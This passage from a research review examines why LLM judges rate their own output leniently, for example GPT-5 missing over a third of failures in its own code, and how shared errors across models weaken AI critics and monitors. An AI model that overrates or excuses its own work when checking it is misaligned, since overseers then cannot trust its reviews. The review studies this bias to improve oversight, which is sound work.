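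Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to a drive to stay consistent with earlier commitments. They also found that the model gave too much weight to advice that contradicted its answer. These two effects could help explain why a model asked to rate its own patch may defend it, while models told to review their answers sometimes abandon correct ones.

An answer can influence later judgements even when the model didn't choose it. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, placed a "Yes" or "No" in the earlier turn of 22 openly available models, as the answer to a question such as "Is chess a sport?". The model then answered a different question about chess. If *ℓ* is the log-odds of answering yes to the second question, the effect is

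*κ* = *ℓ*(after "Yes") − *ℓ*(after "No").

A positive *κ* means the first answer pulls the second the same way. The conversations differed by a single word, so that word caused any difference in the second answer. Removing one direction from the model's activations left at most 17% of the effect in any model. But the first answer sometimes pushed the second the opposite way, so the models weren't simply agreeing with themselves. Armstrong varied what the earlier answer was, not who produced it, so the experiment shows that text in a model's turn can steer its judgement but doesn't explain why its own patches gain more than others'.

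Models can show self-attribution bias even when judging work they didn't produce. Khullar and colleagues found shifts in ratings across the 200 computer-use scenarios, none of which the tested models had produced. On a fixed set of essays about ethical dilemmas, the average shift ranged from +0.74 for Claude 3.5 Haiku to −2.42 for Gemma 3 27B. Some of these shifts were large, but their direction is unclear because the table's caption describes negative values as self-critical, while the text says that models more often favoured themselves.

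### What tests on fixed examples miss

Asking for a review as a follow-up question in the same conversation is convenient because it is easy to add and the software can reuse computation already stored for the conversation. A developer would normally test this format first on a fixed collection of patches that the monitored model didn't write, so the bias may not appear in that test.

Khullar and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.99 for both own-turn formats when Claude Sonnet 4 judged fixed patches from GPT-5, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 when GPT-5 judged its own. Because the judges differ, the drop could reflect the judge as well as authorship. The drop from GPT-5's own baseline of 0.99 doesn't have this problem, and neither does the broader pattern across pairs of models.

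The bias can also make a threshold unsafe. Suppose a developer accepts patches rated 7 or higher because only 5 of 100 failing patches in the test set score that high. Another 15 score 5 or 6. If the model rates failing patches two points higher when judging its own work, it will accept all 20, raising the false acceptance rate from 5% to 20%. Rerunning the original test won't reveal the increase.

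A better test is to have the model write new patches, then rate each one in the format the agent will use and run the software's tests on it. Even this may not cover long tasks. Khullar and colleagues didn't study conversations with many turns, or agents that summarise earlier messages to save space, so it is unknown whether the bias grows or fades over long tasks.

*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) compared how many comments review bots left on code changes written by the same product and by other products. These data from actual code reviews show no obvious shortage of criticism for the same product's changes.

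| Review bot | Comments on other products' code | Comments on the same product's code |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1.49 | 2.35 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Devin | 1.09 | 1.80 |
| Amazon Q | 4.94 | 8.08 |

Three of the four bots left more comments on code from their own product, by 58% to 65% on average. A few changes with many comments produced most of this difference, which was small for the typical change. The bots reviewed different code in the two columns, and longer or worse changes would attract more comments. A reviewer can also leave several minor comments and still miss a serious bug. These counts therefore don't contradict the self-attribution results, which compare ratings of the same patch in different places.

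### Telling a judge whose work it is reading

Khullar and colleagues also tested the effect of labels. They kept insecure patches in the baseline format and either told the model that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or said nothing about the author. Each model's average risk ratings usually differed by no more than 0.5 points on a 10-point scale across these conditions. Moving the patch into the model's own turn lowered the ratings much more.

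Chae, Kim and colleagues found a clear effect of labels in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each choose 20 items from a pool of 200 story elements, such as one-sentence descriptions of a character or an event. The same ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, such as originality and coherence. The models didn't have to write anything when choosing, so a judge couldn't recognise a model by its prose style.

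Each model made 30 selections. For each judge, the researchers formed 40 pairs, some of which reused a selection, by matching one of its own selections with one by another model that it had scored almost equally without labels. They then told the judge that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model", and tried both labels on every selection. Their statistical model is

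score = *β*₀ + *β*_L × (self-label) + *β*_A × (actually own) + *β*_LA × (both) + other terms,

where each item in brackets is 1 if true and 0 if not, and the other terms account for differences between judges and selections. The self-label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the other label (*β*_L). Actual authorship changed them by only 0.02, and the label's effect was almost the same on the judge's own selections as on others' (*β*_LA = −0.01). A false label worked as well as a true one.

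All ten judges scored selections higher under the self-label, but not all in the same way. The table shows how far each judge's scores moved from the ones it gave without a label.

| Judge | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
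| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

Across all ten judges, labeling work as the judge's own raised scores by about 0.15 points on average, and labeling it as another model's lowered them by about 0.28. The second effect therefore accounts for nearly two thirds of the 0.43-point difference between the two labels. Telling a critic that someone else wrote a patch might make it stricter, but without an independent standard to compare them with, these scores can't show whether stricter judging is more accurate.

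Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals written by the models and rephrased by another model to reduce differences in style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the self-label raised the overall score by 0.196 and the novelty score by 0.244, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.116.

### Why the label experiments disagree

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a small effect. On a scale from 0 to 10, the 0.43-point effect on story selections becomes 0.72 points, and the effect on research proposals becomes 0.22. Khullar and colleagues' ratings usually differed by no more than 0.5, so they could contain an effect as large as the one on proposals. Only the effect on stories is clearly larger than the differences they observed.

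*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested newer models with a different kind of label, the filename. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored the writing in 90 texts by models from the same three developers. The filename attributed each text to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, a person or nobody.

| Experiment | Effect of the self-label | On a 0–10 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Khullar and colleagues, insecure patches | Usually within 0.5 of other labels | Up to about 0.5 |
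| Chae and colleagues, story selections | +0.43 on a 1–7 scale | +0.72 |
| Chae and colleagues, research proposals | +0.196 on a 1–10 scale | +0.22 |
| Popov, GPT-6.1 Sol on OpenAI texts | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Popov, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on Anthropic texts | +0.02, not significant | +0.02 |
| Popov, Gemini 4 Argon on Google texts | +0.16 | +0.16 |

The choice of models can't easily explain why the results differ. Khullar and colleagues tested none of the models used in the other two studies. But Popov tested the newest models and found the smallest effects for two of them, which counts against the possibility that newer models are more sensitive to labels.

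The wording of the label probably matters. "Your own selection" identifies the judge as the author, and the prompt adds that it chose these elements as the most useful for a story. When a filename contains "Claude", the judge has to connect the name with itself, and the name can also suggest good or bad quality. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores for Claude's blog posts dropped from 60% to 18% when they were labeled as Gemini's. Gemini also gave low scores to posts labeled with its own name, so the labels affected more than self-preference. But Khullar and colleagues' labels addressed the model directly, so the use of real names can't explain the small effect they found.

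Labels may also have more influence on tasks where the item itself gives the judge less evidence of its quality. An insecure patch contains a specific fault that a judge can point to, whereas the originality of a set of story elements is largely a matter of taste. The smaller effect on research proposals fits this explanation, but Chae and colleagues say they haven't tested labels on tasks with checkable answers.

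Average ratings can also hide effects on individual texts. In a separate experiment with four documents he had written, Popov compared the "Claude" label with the labels of its two rivals. Sonnet 5.5 scored documents an average of 0.10 points lower under its own name, but the difference for individual documents ranged from −0.56 to +0.75. Khullar and colleagues' close averages could hide similar differences, which would matter to an agent that decides on one patch at a time.

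The way the text reaches the judge can also change the result. For Popov's shortest document, the "Claude" label raised Sonnet's score from 3.56 to 4.25 when he sent the text through an outside service. In Claude's own software, the label had almost no effect on pasted text (5.57 and 5.58) and lowered the score of an uploaded file from 4.77 to 4.49. This was an exploratory check of one document, but it means that two experiments using the same label can get different results.

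The data could therefore reflect an effect of task, wording, delivery or some combination of these, and no experiment has varied them separately. Having models rate patches with known test results under Chae and colleagues' two labels would show whether their effect extends to code. It would also show whether a label shifts all ratings equally or makes failing patches harder to tell from passing ones, as placement in the model's own turn does.

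## Tests of self-recognition and familiarity as causes

Khullar and colleagues could not tell whether a model rates its own patches highly because it recognises them or because the text is familiar. Other researchers have tested both explanations by training models to recognise their own work, comparing texts of similar perplexity, and rewording answers. Recognition and self-preference are usually correlated, and perplexity alone doesn't explain the bias. But a model may claim to have written a text because it likes or agrees with it, which weakens the evidence that recognition causes self-preference.

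### Recognising and preferring news summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7b-chat summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also include summaries by people. They then showed each model an article with one of its own summaries and one from another source. In separate prompts, they asked it which summary was better and which one it had written.

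All three models identified their own summaries more than half the time, and GPT-4 was right in 73.5% of cases. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of the two stronger models. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed GPT-4's preference in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%, so the researchers averaged each model's confidence over both orders.

The researchers did not measure the quality of the summaries independently, but they found indirect evidence of bias. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with an average confidence of 0.7, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own with 0.6. These figures add up to 1.3, but they would add up to 1 if the two models agreed on quality. The sum was above 1 for each pair of models, so at least some of the time both models preferred their own summary of the same article.

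Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognize their own summaries. Accuracy on the remaining articles rose above 90%, and the models' preference for their own summaries also rose. Across versions fine-tuned in ways that raised or lowered self-recognition, self-preference increased roughly linearly with self-recognition. Fine-tuning on one collection of articles had a similar effect on summaries of articles from the other.

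### What the fine-tuning shows about cause

Fine-tuning might change both scores for a reason unrelated to recognition. To check this, the researchers trained other versions to choose the longer summary, the one with more vowels, or the more readable one. They also trained one version to always answer "1" and another to answer at random. All of these models showed the same linear relationship between the two scores.

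The controls show that the relation doesn't depend on training a model specifically to recognise itself, but they don't establish that recognition causes the preference. If learning to notice length changes both scores, length could affect each one separately. It could also be the cue the model uses to recognise its own text, which would make it part of the proposed explanation rather than an alternative. Panickssery and colleagues make this point and describe their results as initial evidence.

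Self-preference could also cause apparent self-recognition, since a model asked which summary it wrote may name the one it thinks is better. The researchers tested a related possibility, that models recognise their summaries after fine-tuning because the summaries have improved. Judges slightly preferred the summaries written before fine-tuning, giving the new ones an average score of 0.46, so better writing doesn't explain the change in recognition. This result doesn't rule out that a model uses its opinion of a summary to guess who wrote it.

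A model's confidence that it wrote a summary can be closely linked to its confidence that the summary is better, even if the model is often wrong about who wrote it. Llama 2 was often wrong about authorship before any fine-tuning, yet the two correlated at 0.73 on XSUM summaries, where 1 means they always rank the examples in the same order. The correlation was only 0.41 for GPT-3.5, which was better at recognising its work.

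Fine-tuning trained the models to choose their own summary from a pair, and the preference test used the same kind of pair. Some of the increase in self-preference could also be a learned habit of choosing their own text. A test in which the fine-tuned models rated one summary at a time would be less open to this objection.

### Ten models asked who wrote a text

Later work cast doubt on whether models can recognise their own text at all. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) used security-style tests in *Self-Recognition in Language Models* and were more sceptical than Panickssery and colleagues. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tried to resolve the disagreement by testing ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, ranging from stories to technical explanations, and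 all ten then judged every text.

In one task, a model saw a single text and said whether it had written it. Since only a tenth of the texts were its own, a model that always answered no would be right 90% of the time. Average accuracy was 82.1% for the short texts and 72.3% for the long ones, and no model did better than 90%. In the other task, the model chose which of the ten authors had written the text. Accuracy was between 10% and 11%, about the same as guessing.

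For the long texts, 97.7% of the guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although these models had written only 40% of the texts. Just four of the ten models ever named themselves. The models' written reasoning often associated good writing with GPT and Claude, and GPT-5 ruled out its own name on the premise that GPT-5 had not yet been released.

These results show that a model's answer about who wrote a text is a poor measure of what it can detect. If every model had named GPT-4.1 for every text, accuracy would have been 10%, however much each could tell from the style. A model can also answer wrongly because of its beliefs about which models exist. Panickssery and colleagues avoided some of these problems by showing the model two texts and making it choose which was its own. Their test also had fewer possible authors and covered only summaries.

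### Responding to authorship without reporting it

A model can distinguish its own text from others' and still deny having written it. Suppose it gives a 5% probability of having written each of its own texts and 1% for every other text. Its probabilities separate the two groups perfectly, but it will answer no every time. GPT-4 came close to this when Panickssery and colleagues showed it one summary at a time. It was the only one of the three models that could tell authors apart in this format, but it very rarely said it had written a summary, even when it had.

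Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a similar gap in newer models that judged whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written the AI messages, but GPT-5.4 labeled at most 7% of its own messages as AI, and Opus at most 14%. Opus's confidence ratings were more informative than its labels. It rated a random AI message as more AI-like than a random human one 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt. The task was unusually hard because the models had revised their messages after students pointed out what still sounded artificial.

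A strict threshold doesn't explain every failure. Laubrock also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on six openly available models. The probes separated human from AI texts well, but the models' answers did not. The answers often ranked human texts as more likely to be AI than the AI texts, and no change of threshold can correct a reversed ranking. The activations contained the information needed to tell the texts apart, but the models used it wrongly or not at all when answering. Laubrock cites Zhou and colleagues (2026), who found the same gap when models were asked whether they had written a text themselves.

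Experiments that alter a model's activations show that its claims of authorship depend on more than the text. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) reports that the model could distinguish its own writing from people's when length gave no clue, and that a direction in its activations was related to this ability. Moving the activations along that direction made the model more or less likely to treat a text as its own.

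G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, found a similar kind of control in the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is good at recognising its own one-sentence summaries. On average, the model assigned a probability of 0.85 to having written its own summaries and 0.16 to having written human ones. G. then shifted the activations along a direction linked to entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about what comes next. A strong shift towards low entropy raised the probability to about 0.99 for both kinds of summary, and a strong shift towards high entropy lowered it to about 0.05 for both.

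The effect depended on where G. made the change. Shifting the activations for the text before the summary raised or lowered the model's claims of authorship as expected. Shifting only those for the summary itself made the model deny writing its own summaries, whichever the direction of the shift. A model's claim of authorship therefore depends partly on the surrounding context and can change while the summary stays the same. Llama reported its authorship accurately before the intervention, so this is evidence of how such reports arise, not of hidden recognition.

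*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) presents evidence that a language model uses different mechanisms to respond to its own text and to report whether it wrote that text. The model's predictions become more certain when it continues text it has generated, and this effect depends partly on how surprising it finds the text. To test reporting, the researchers placed outside text in the model's reply and asked whether someone else had inserted it. The model gave probabilities of 0.56 to 0.99 that someone had.

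Replacing the stored activations for the user's message with ones from a run in which the model had intended to write that content lowered the probability to below 0.01 in four of the five subject areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. The model seems to check the text in its reply against a record of what it was about to write. A critic in a new session has no such record, although the text may be just as predictable to it. A critic could therefore respond to its own writing without being able to say that it wrote it, but the study didn't test critics.

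Message roles are another cue for self-recognition. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) placed identical messages in the assistant, user and system roles and compared the activations. In 13 of 25 openly available models, the activations contained a distinct pattern for the model's own role. Removing a few directions from each layer eliminated recognition in seven of the models and modes tested. Because the messages were identical, the pattern reflects the role, not the writing style. It could therefore contribute to self-attribution bias, but not to a preference for the model's own unlabelled text in a new session.

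### A preference for predictable text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed the familiarity explanation, in which judges overrate any text with low perplexity, whoever wrote it. For a text of *N* pieces,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(piece | earlier text)),

where *p* is the probability the model gives to each piece. If the model gives every piece a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. If it gives every piece a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2.

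The researchers first measured self-preference in eight models, using conversations for which people had chosen the better of two answers. The bias score is how often a judge agreed with people when they preferred its own answer, minus how often it agreed when they preferred the other answer. GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time when people preferred its answer and 42.5% when they didn't, so its score was 0.52, the highest of the eight. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons, so the cases where they didn't are unusual, and any judge might find them harder.

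To test their explanation, Wataoka and colleagues sorted pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared how often models and people chose the first answer. Five of the six models in this test tended to favour the answer with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people. The researchers then separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from pairs that did not. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six models chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers.

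The familiarity explanation predicts this result, but the test left out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 because their perplexities were unavailable, so it provides no evidence about the model with the strongest bias. In later tests, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also reacted to perplexity more than people did, but the data contained no answers by those models, so the tests could not show whether authorship had an additional effect.

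One of the six models also fits the explanation poorly. The judge oasst-pythia-12b favoured low-perplexity text more strongly than people did, yet slightly undervalued its own answers. The models' own answers generally had lower perplexity, so a preference for familiar text should have raised this model's ratings of its own answers, and something else must have outweighed that effect.

A famous text can also be familiar to a model without the model recognising it as its own. G. found that Llama-3.1-70B had very low entropy on memorised passages, such as Shakespeare or the Declaration of Independence, but almost never claimed to have written them. If judges overrate memorised passages as much as their own writing, familiarity would be enough to explain the bias; otherwise, recognition would be the better explanation. Testing this would require human ratings of the same passages, since famous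 texts may deserve high ratings.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* reports that the "own" label changed scores for identical items, which were equally familiar in both conditions. Familiarity therefore cannot explain every bias towards one's own work, but this result does not show what happens when the judge sees no label.

### Checking one requirement at a time

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compared the two explanations on tasks with clear requirements. Twelve models wrote answers and also judged them using rubrics. A rubric is a list of conditions that an answer must meet, such as containing no commas, and the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each condition.

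The answers came from three benchmarks. IFEval contains 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the judge determines whether a piece of code would pass each of 5,685 tests. HealthBench contains medical conversations with human-written criteria, many of which are subjective, so its reference label was the majority verdict of five models from different families.

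If *F* is the judge's false acceptance rate, calculated over requirements that an answer fails, then

self-preference ratio = *F*(own answers) / average *F*(answers by models from other families).

A ratio of 1 means that the judge is equally lenient with both. The table shows results for six judges on LiveCodeBench.

| Judge | *F*, own code | *F*, other families' code | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
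| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it missed more than a third of the failures in its own code. On IFEval, most ratios were close to 1. On HealthBench, after correction for each judge's general strictness, GPT-5 scored itself about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than the panel did, Llama 4 Scout scored itself about 2.6 points higher, and Llama 4 Maverick showed almost no difference.

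Strong models make subtler mistakes, which could raise the ratio without any favouritism. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both models' programs failed. The ratio was still 7.1 against gpt-oss-120B, 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen3-235B. But two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, so this comparison doesn't hold the error fixed, unlike the strictest version of Roytburg and colleagues' replacement control. If GPT-5 misread a problem when writing its code, it may misread it again when judging.

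The ratio can also be high when another model wrote the code. When gpt-oss-120B was the judge, the ratio was 9.0 for GPT-5's failures and 6.0 for its own. When GPT-5 judged gpt-oss-120B's failures, the ratio was 11.9. Both models come from OpenAI, so the cause could be a shared style, shared mistakes or both.

On IFEval, bias was much stronger when judges chose between two answers than when they checked requirements or gave a score. Pombal and colleagues suggest that judges can identify their own answers more easily in a direct comparison. This fits the summary experiments, in which models were worse at recognizing their own writing when they saw only one text.

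When the researchers set Claude Sonnet 4.5 to use low, medium or high reasoning effort on IFEval, its ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6, even though its accuracy also rose, from 84% to about 92%. The ratio can rise because the judge catches more of other models' failures, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that Claude accepted more of its own. Majority voting among five judges from different families reduced the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20.2 to 4.2.

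### Comparing perplexity and recognition directly

If familiarity fully explains self-preference, the ratio should fall to 1 when a judge's own answers and other models' answers are equally familiar. Pombal and colleagues tested this with the nine openly available judges by sorting all the answers each judge saw into four groups by perplexity. Only the lowest-perplexity group contained enough of the judges' own answers for a reliable estimate.

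They also asked each judge whether it had written each answer, and calculated the ratio separately for the answers where it replied yes and those where it replied no. The judge had in fact written all the answers in the last two columns. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | Lowest-perplexity group | Judge says it wrote the answer | Judge says it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 (1.10–2.61) | 1.88 (1.75–2.02) | 0.72 (0.67–0.78) |
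| HealthBench | 1.03 (1.01–1.06) | 1.01 (0.99–1.03) | 0.78 (0.67–0.94) |
| IFEval | 0.94 (0.89–1.03) | 1.16 (1.06–1.29) | 1.09 (0.99–1.21) |

The code results are the strongest evidence that perplexity is not the whole explanation, because judges were still about 50% more likely to accept failures in their own work. On HealthBench the excess was only 3%, and on IFEval there was none. The perplexity match is also approximate, because the lowest-perplexity group covers a quarter of all answers, and a judge's own answers may still be more familiar to it than the others in that group.

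Judges were almost twice as lenient with code they said they had written as with code from other model families, and they were stricter than usual with their own code when they said they hadn't written it. On HealthBench, judges treated the answers they claimed about the same as other models' answers and were harsher only on those they disowned. On IFEval, the intervals for claimed and disowned answers overlap widely.

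This comparison doesn't establish that recognition causes leniency. Bai and colleagues found that models associate good writing with particular authors, and a judge may claim code as its own because the code looks correct, which would also lead it to accept the code. Judges also differ in how readily they claim authorship, so the two columns may contain different mixtures of judges. A stronger test would change how recognisable an answer is without changing its quality.

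### Changing a few words, or a whole answer

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, used multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Five models, from Qwen2.5-7B to DeepSeek-V3, each chose an option and explained their reasoning. Each model then judged its own answer against another model's. The analysis kept only pairs with one right and one wrong answer, and only verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the answers changed.

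When the judge's own answer was the wrong one, its preference for that answer correlated at 0.63 with its recognition of the answer as its own. Mahbub and Feng then had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Every judge became less likely to recognise its own answers and less likely to choose them when they were wrong. Recognition fell more in the stronger models.

To check whether the substitutions had worked by making the answers worse, the researchers showed the same original and altered answers to judges that had written neither answer in the pair. These judges changed their preferences much less. People who compared 500 examples also rated the two versions as equal in quality. The effect therefore depends on whether the judge wrote one of the answers, which is good evidence that the wording itself contributes to self-preference.

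Mahbub and Feng's word-substitution test doesn't separate recognition from familiarity, because replacing a word can affect both. They chose small edits partly because methods for detecting machine-written text rely on them. Changing a few words raises a model's perplexity more on text it wrote than on human writing. A judge that merely favored predictable text would therefore also lose some of its preference for its own output. Measuring perplexity before and after the substitutions would show how much of that loss is explained by the text becoming less predictable.

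In the next experiment, the researchers left the judge's answer unchanged and had the judge rewrite its rival's answer in its own words. The judge then identified its own answer more often and was more likely to prefer it when that answer was wrong, even though having both answers in its style should have given it less reason to favour its own.

Familiarity alone does not easily explain this result, since the rewriting should have made the rival's answer more familiar to the judge. Mahbub and Feng propose that judges favour both their own style and the conclusions they would reach themselves, so once the styles match, they choose the answer with that conclusion. A poor paraphrase could also have weakened the rival's reasoning, and the check with independent judges does not rule this out because it applied to the synonym substitutions.

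The rise in recognition also suggests that judges identify their own answers by whether they agree with them. Both answers were now in the judge's words, so style offered little help, but only one gave the option the judge had chosen. If a judge both prefers the answer it agrees with and labels it as its own, recognition and preference will correlate even if neither causes the other. This could partly explain the 0.63 correlation.

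To compare the effects of style and agreement, the researchers swapped the explanations, so the judge saw its chosen option with the other model's reasoning and the other model's option with reasoning the judge had written. The three stronger models became more likely to pick the correct option they had originally rejected when it came with reasoning they had written. The effect of their own writing was therefore large enough to overturn some of their conclusions. The two weaker models became less accurate because the other model's reasoning made their original wrong option more convincing.

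A smaller test suggests style matters for code too. Mahbub and Feng rewrote solutions by Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B in a different programming style and confirmed that the new versions gave the same results on the provided tests. Both models then recognised their own solutions less often and judged more accurately when those solutions were wrong.

An agent could easily make a critic somewhat fairer by lightly rewording the text it judges, but only when the critic is comparing its own work with an alternative. Rewording doesn't correct the critic's mistaken beliefs, and entirely removing its preference for answers that match its beliefs would mean asking it to ignore them.

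### Favouring models trained on related data

If style and agreement are enough to produce the bias, a judge should also favour another model that has learned to write and answer as it does, which can happen when developers train one model on another's text. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, found that judges favour models trained on data generated by the judge itself or by a related model. The preference fell from 19.3% to 8.9% and then 2.8% as the judge became less closely related to the source of the data.

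The judge did not write the answers it was scoring, so correct self-recognition cannot explain these results, but mistaken recognition could. In G.'s experiment, Llama-3.1-70B also identified as its own some summaries written by its earlier version, before chat training, perhaps because they resembled what it would have written. The models that Li and colleagues studied may have learned the source's beliefs and mistakes along with its style, so the results show that similarity is enough to produce the bias, but not which kind of similarity matters.

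A critic can therefore be biased towards an answer it had no part in writing, and knowing who developed the models isn't enough to judge the risk. Pombal and colleagues define a family by developer and model line, but point out that most models are probably related to some degree through similar training data or training on one another's outputs. How to measure that relation is still an open question.

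## Measurements of errors and reasoning faults that models share

A critic can accept a wrong answer without favouring the model that wrote it, if it checks the answer by solving the task again and makes the same mistake. Models from different developers make identical mistakes far more often than chance would predict, and some models repeat their own mistakes almost every time. It is less clear whether models share mistakes because they lack the same facts or because they reason in the same faulty way.

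### How an unbiased critic misses errors

Suppose a model completes 100 tasks and gets 20 wrong. The critic solves each task itself and accepts the model's answer only if it matches its own. If *a* is the chance that the critic also errs on a task the model got wrong, and *b* is the chance that it then makes the identical error,

undetected errors = 20 × *a* × *b*.

Every task in the table is a question with four options, and the critic's accuracy is fixed at 80%. Only the overlap between the critic's errors and the model's errors varies. If the errors are independent, *a* is 0.2, and *b* is 1/3 because there are three wrong options.

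| Overlap in errors | *a* | *b* | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 0.2 | 1/3 | 1.3 | 64 | 98% |
| Partial | 0.7 | 0.6 | 8.4 | 74 | 90% |
| Nearly complete | 0.9 | 0.9 | 16.2 | 78 | 83% |

The false acceptance rate is *a* × *b*, so it rises from 7% to 42% and then 81%, although the critic's accuracy stays the same. The third critic rejects only two right answers, but its review raises accuracy by just three points over no review.

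Unlike this critic, real critics can sometimes spot a faulty step in a task they couldn't solve, which lowers the false acceptance rate. But they also usually see the answer before judging it, which can bias them towards it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal argument that, among sources with equal error rates, the most harmful is the one whose mistakes match the error the model already finds most plausible.

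### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured *b* for more than 350 models. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, they compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On the leaderboard run by Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, the figure for 349 models was 42%. Most of that leaderboard's questions have ten options, so chance agreement is about 13%.

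After adjustment for accuracy and other features, having the same developer raised agreement by 2.2 percentage points on HELM and 6.6 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard. On HELM, accuracy mattered much more. The regression predicts about 74% agreement between two models from different developers that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

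A more accurate critic therefore tends to have a higher *b*, but it also makes fewer errors, which can lower *a*, so undetected errors could rise or fall. A measure in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reflects both factors. It is the share of cases in which two models give the same wrong answer, out of all cases in which at least one of them is wrong. For the three critics in the table, it would be 4%, 32% and 74%.

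Models from different developers can also give the same wrong answers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 chose the same option on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, yet Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models.

Newer models also share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 four-option questions. On questions that models got wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

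The 87% may not be comparable with the 60% on HELM, because there are two ways to count agreement within a group. If eight of ten failing models choose option B and the other two choose C, 80% choose the most common error, but only 64% of the possible pairs of models agree.

Models can also appear to share an error when the answer key is wrong. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer, which the key marked wrong. Six of those questions had an incorrect key or more than one correct option. Bradley regards these as exceptions, since the key is usually right even on questions that many models fail.

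### Adjusting for accuracy and difficulty

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

To calculate observed agreement, suppose each model draws its answer at random according to the probabilities it gives the options. The observed agreement is the chance that the two answers match, averaged over all questions. Expected agreement is the same figure for two independent models of the same accuracy. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and every question has *k* options, then

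expected agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*k* − 1).

In the example with 100 tasks, expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 0.653. Observed agreement is the share of answers the critic accepts, which is 65.3%, 82.4% or 94.2%. The similarity scores are therefore 0, 0.49 and 0.83. A score of 1 means the two models always agree, and a negative score means they agree less often than independent models would.

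Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group that came from other developers. The more accurate models were more similar to each other, so their remaining mistakes overlapped more. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

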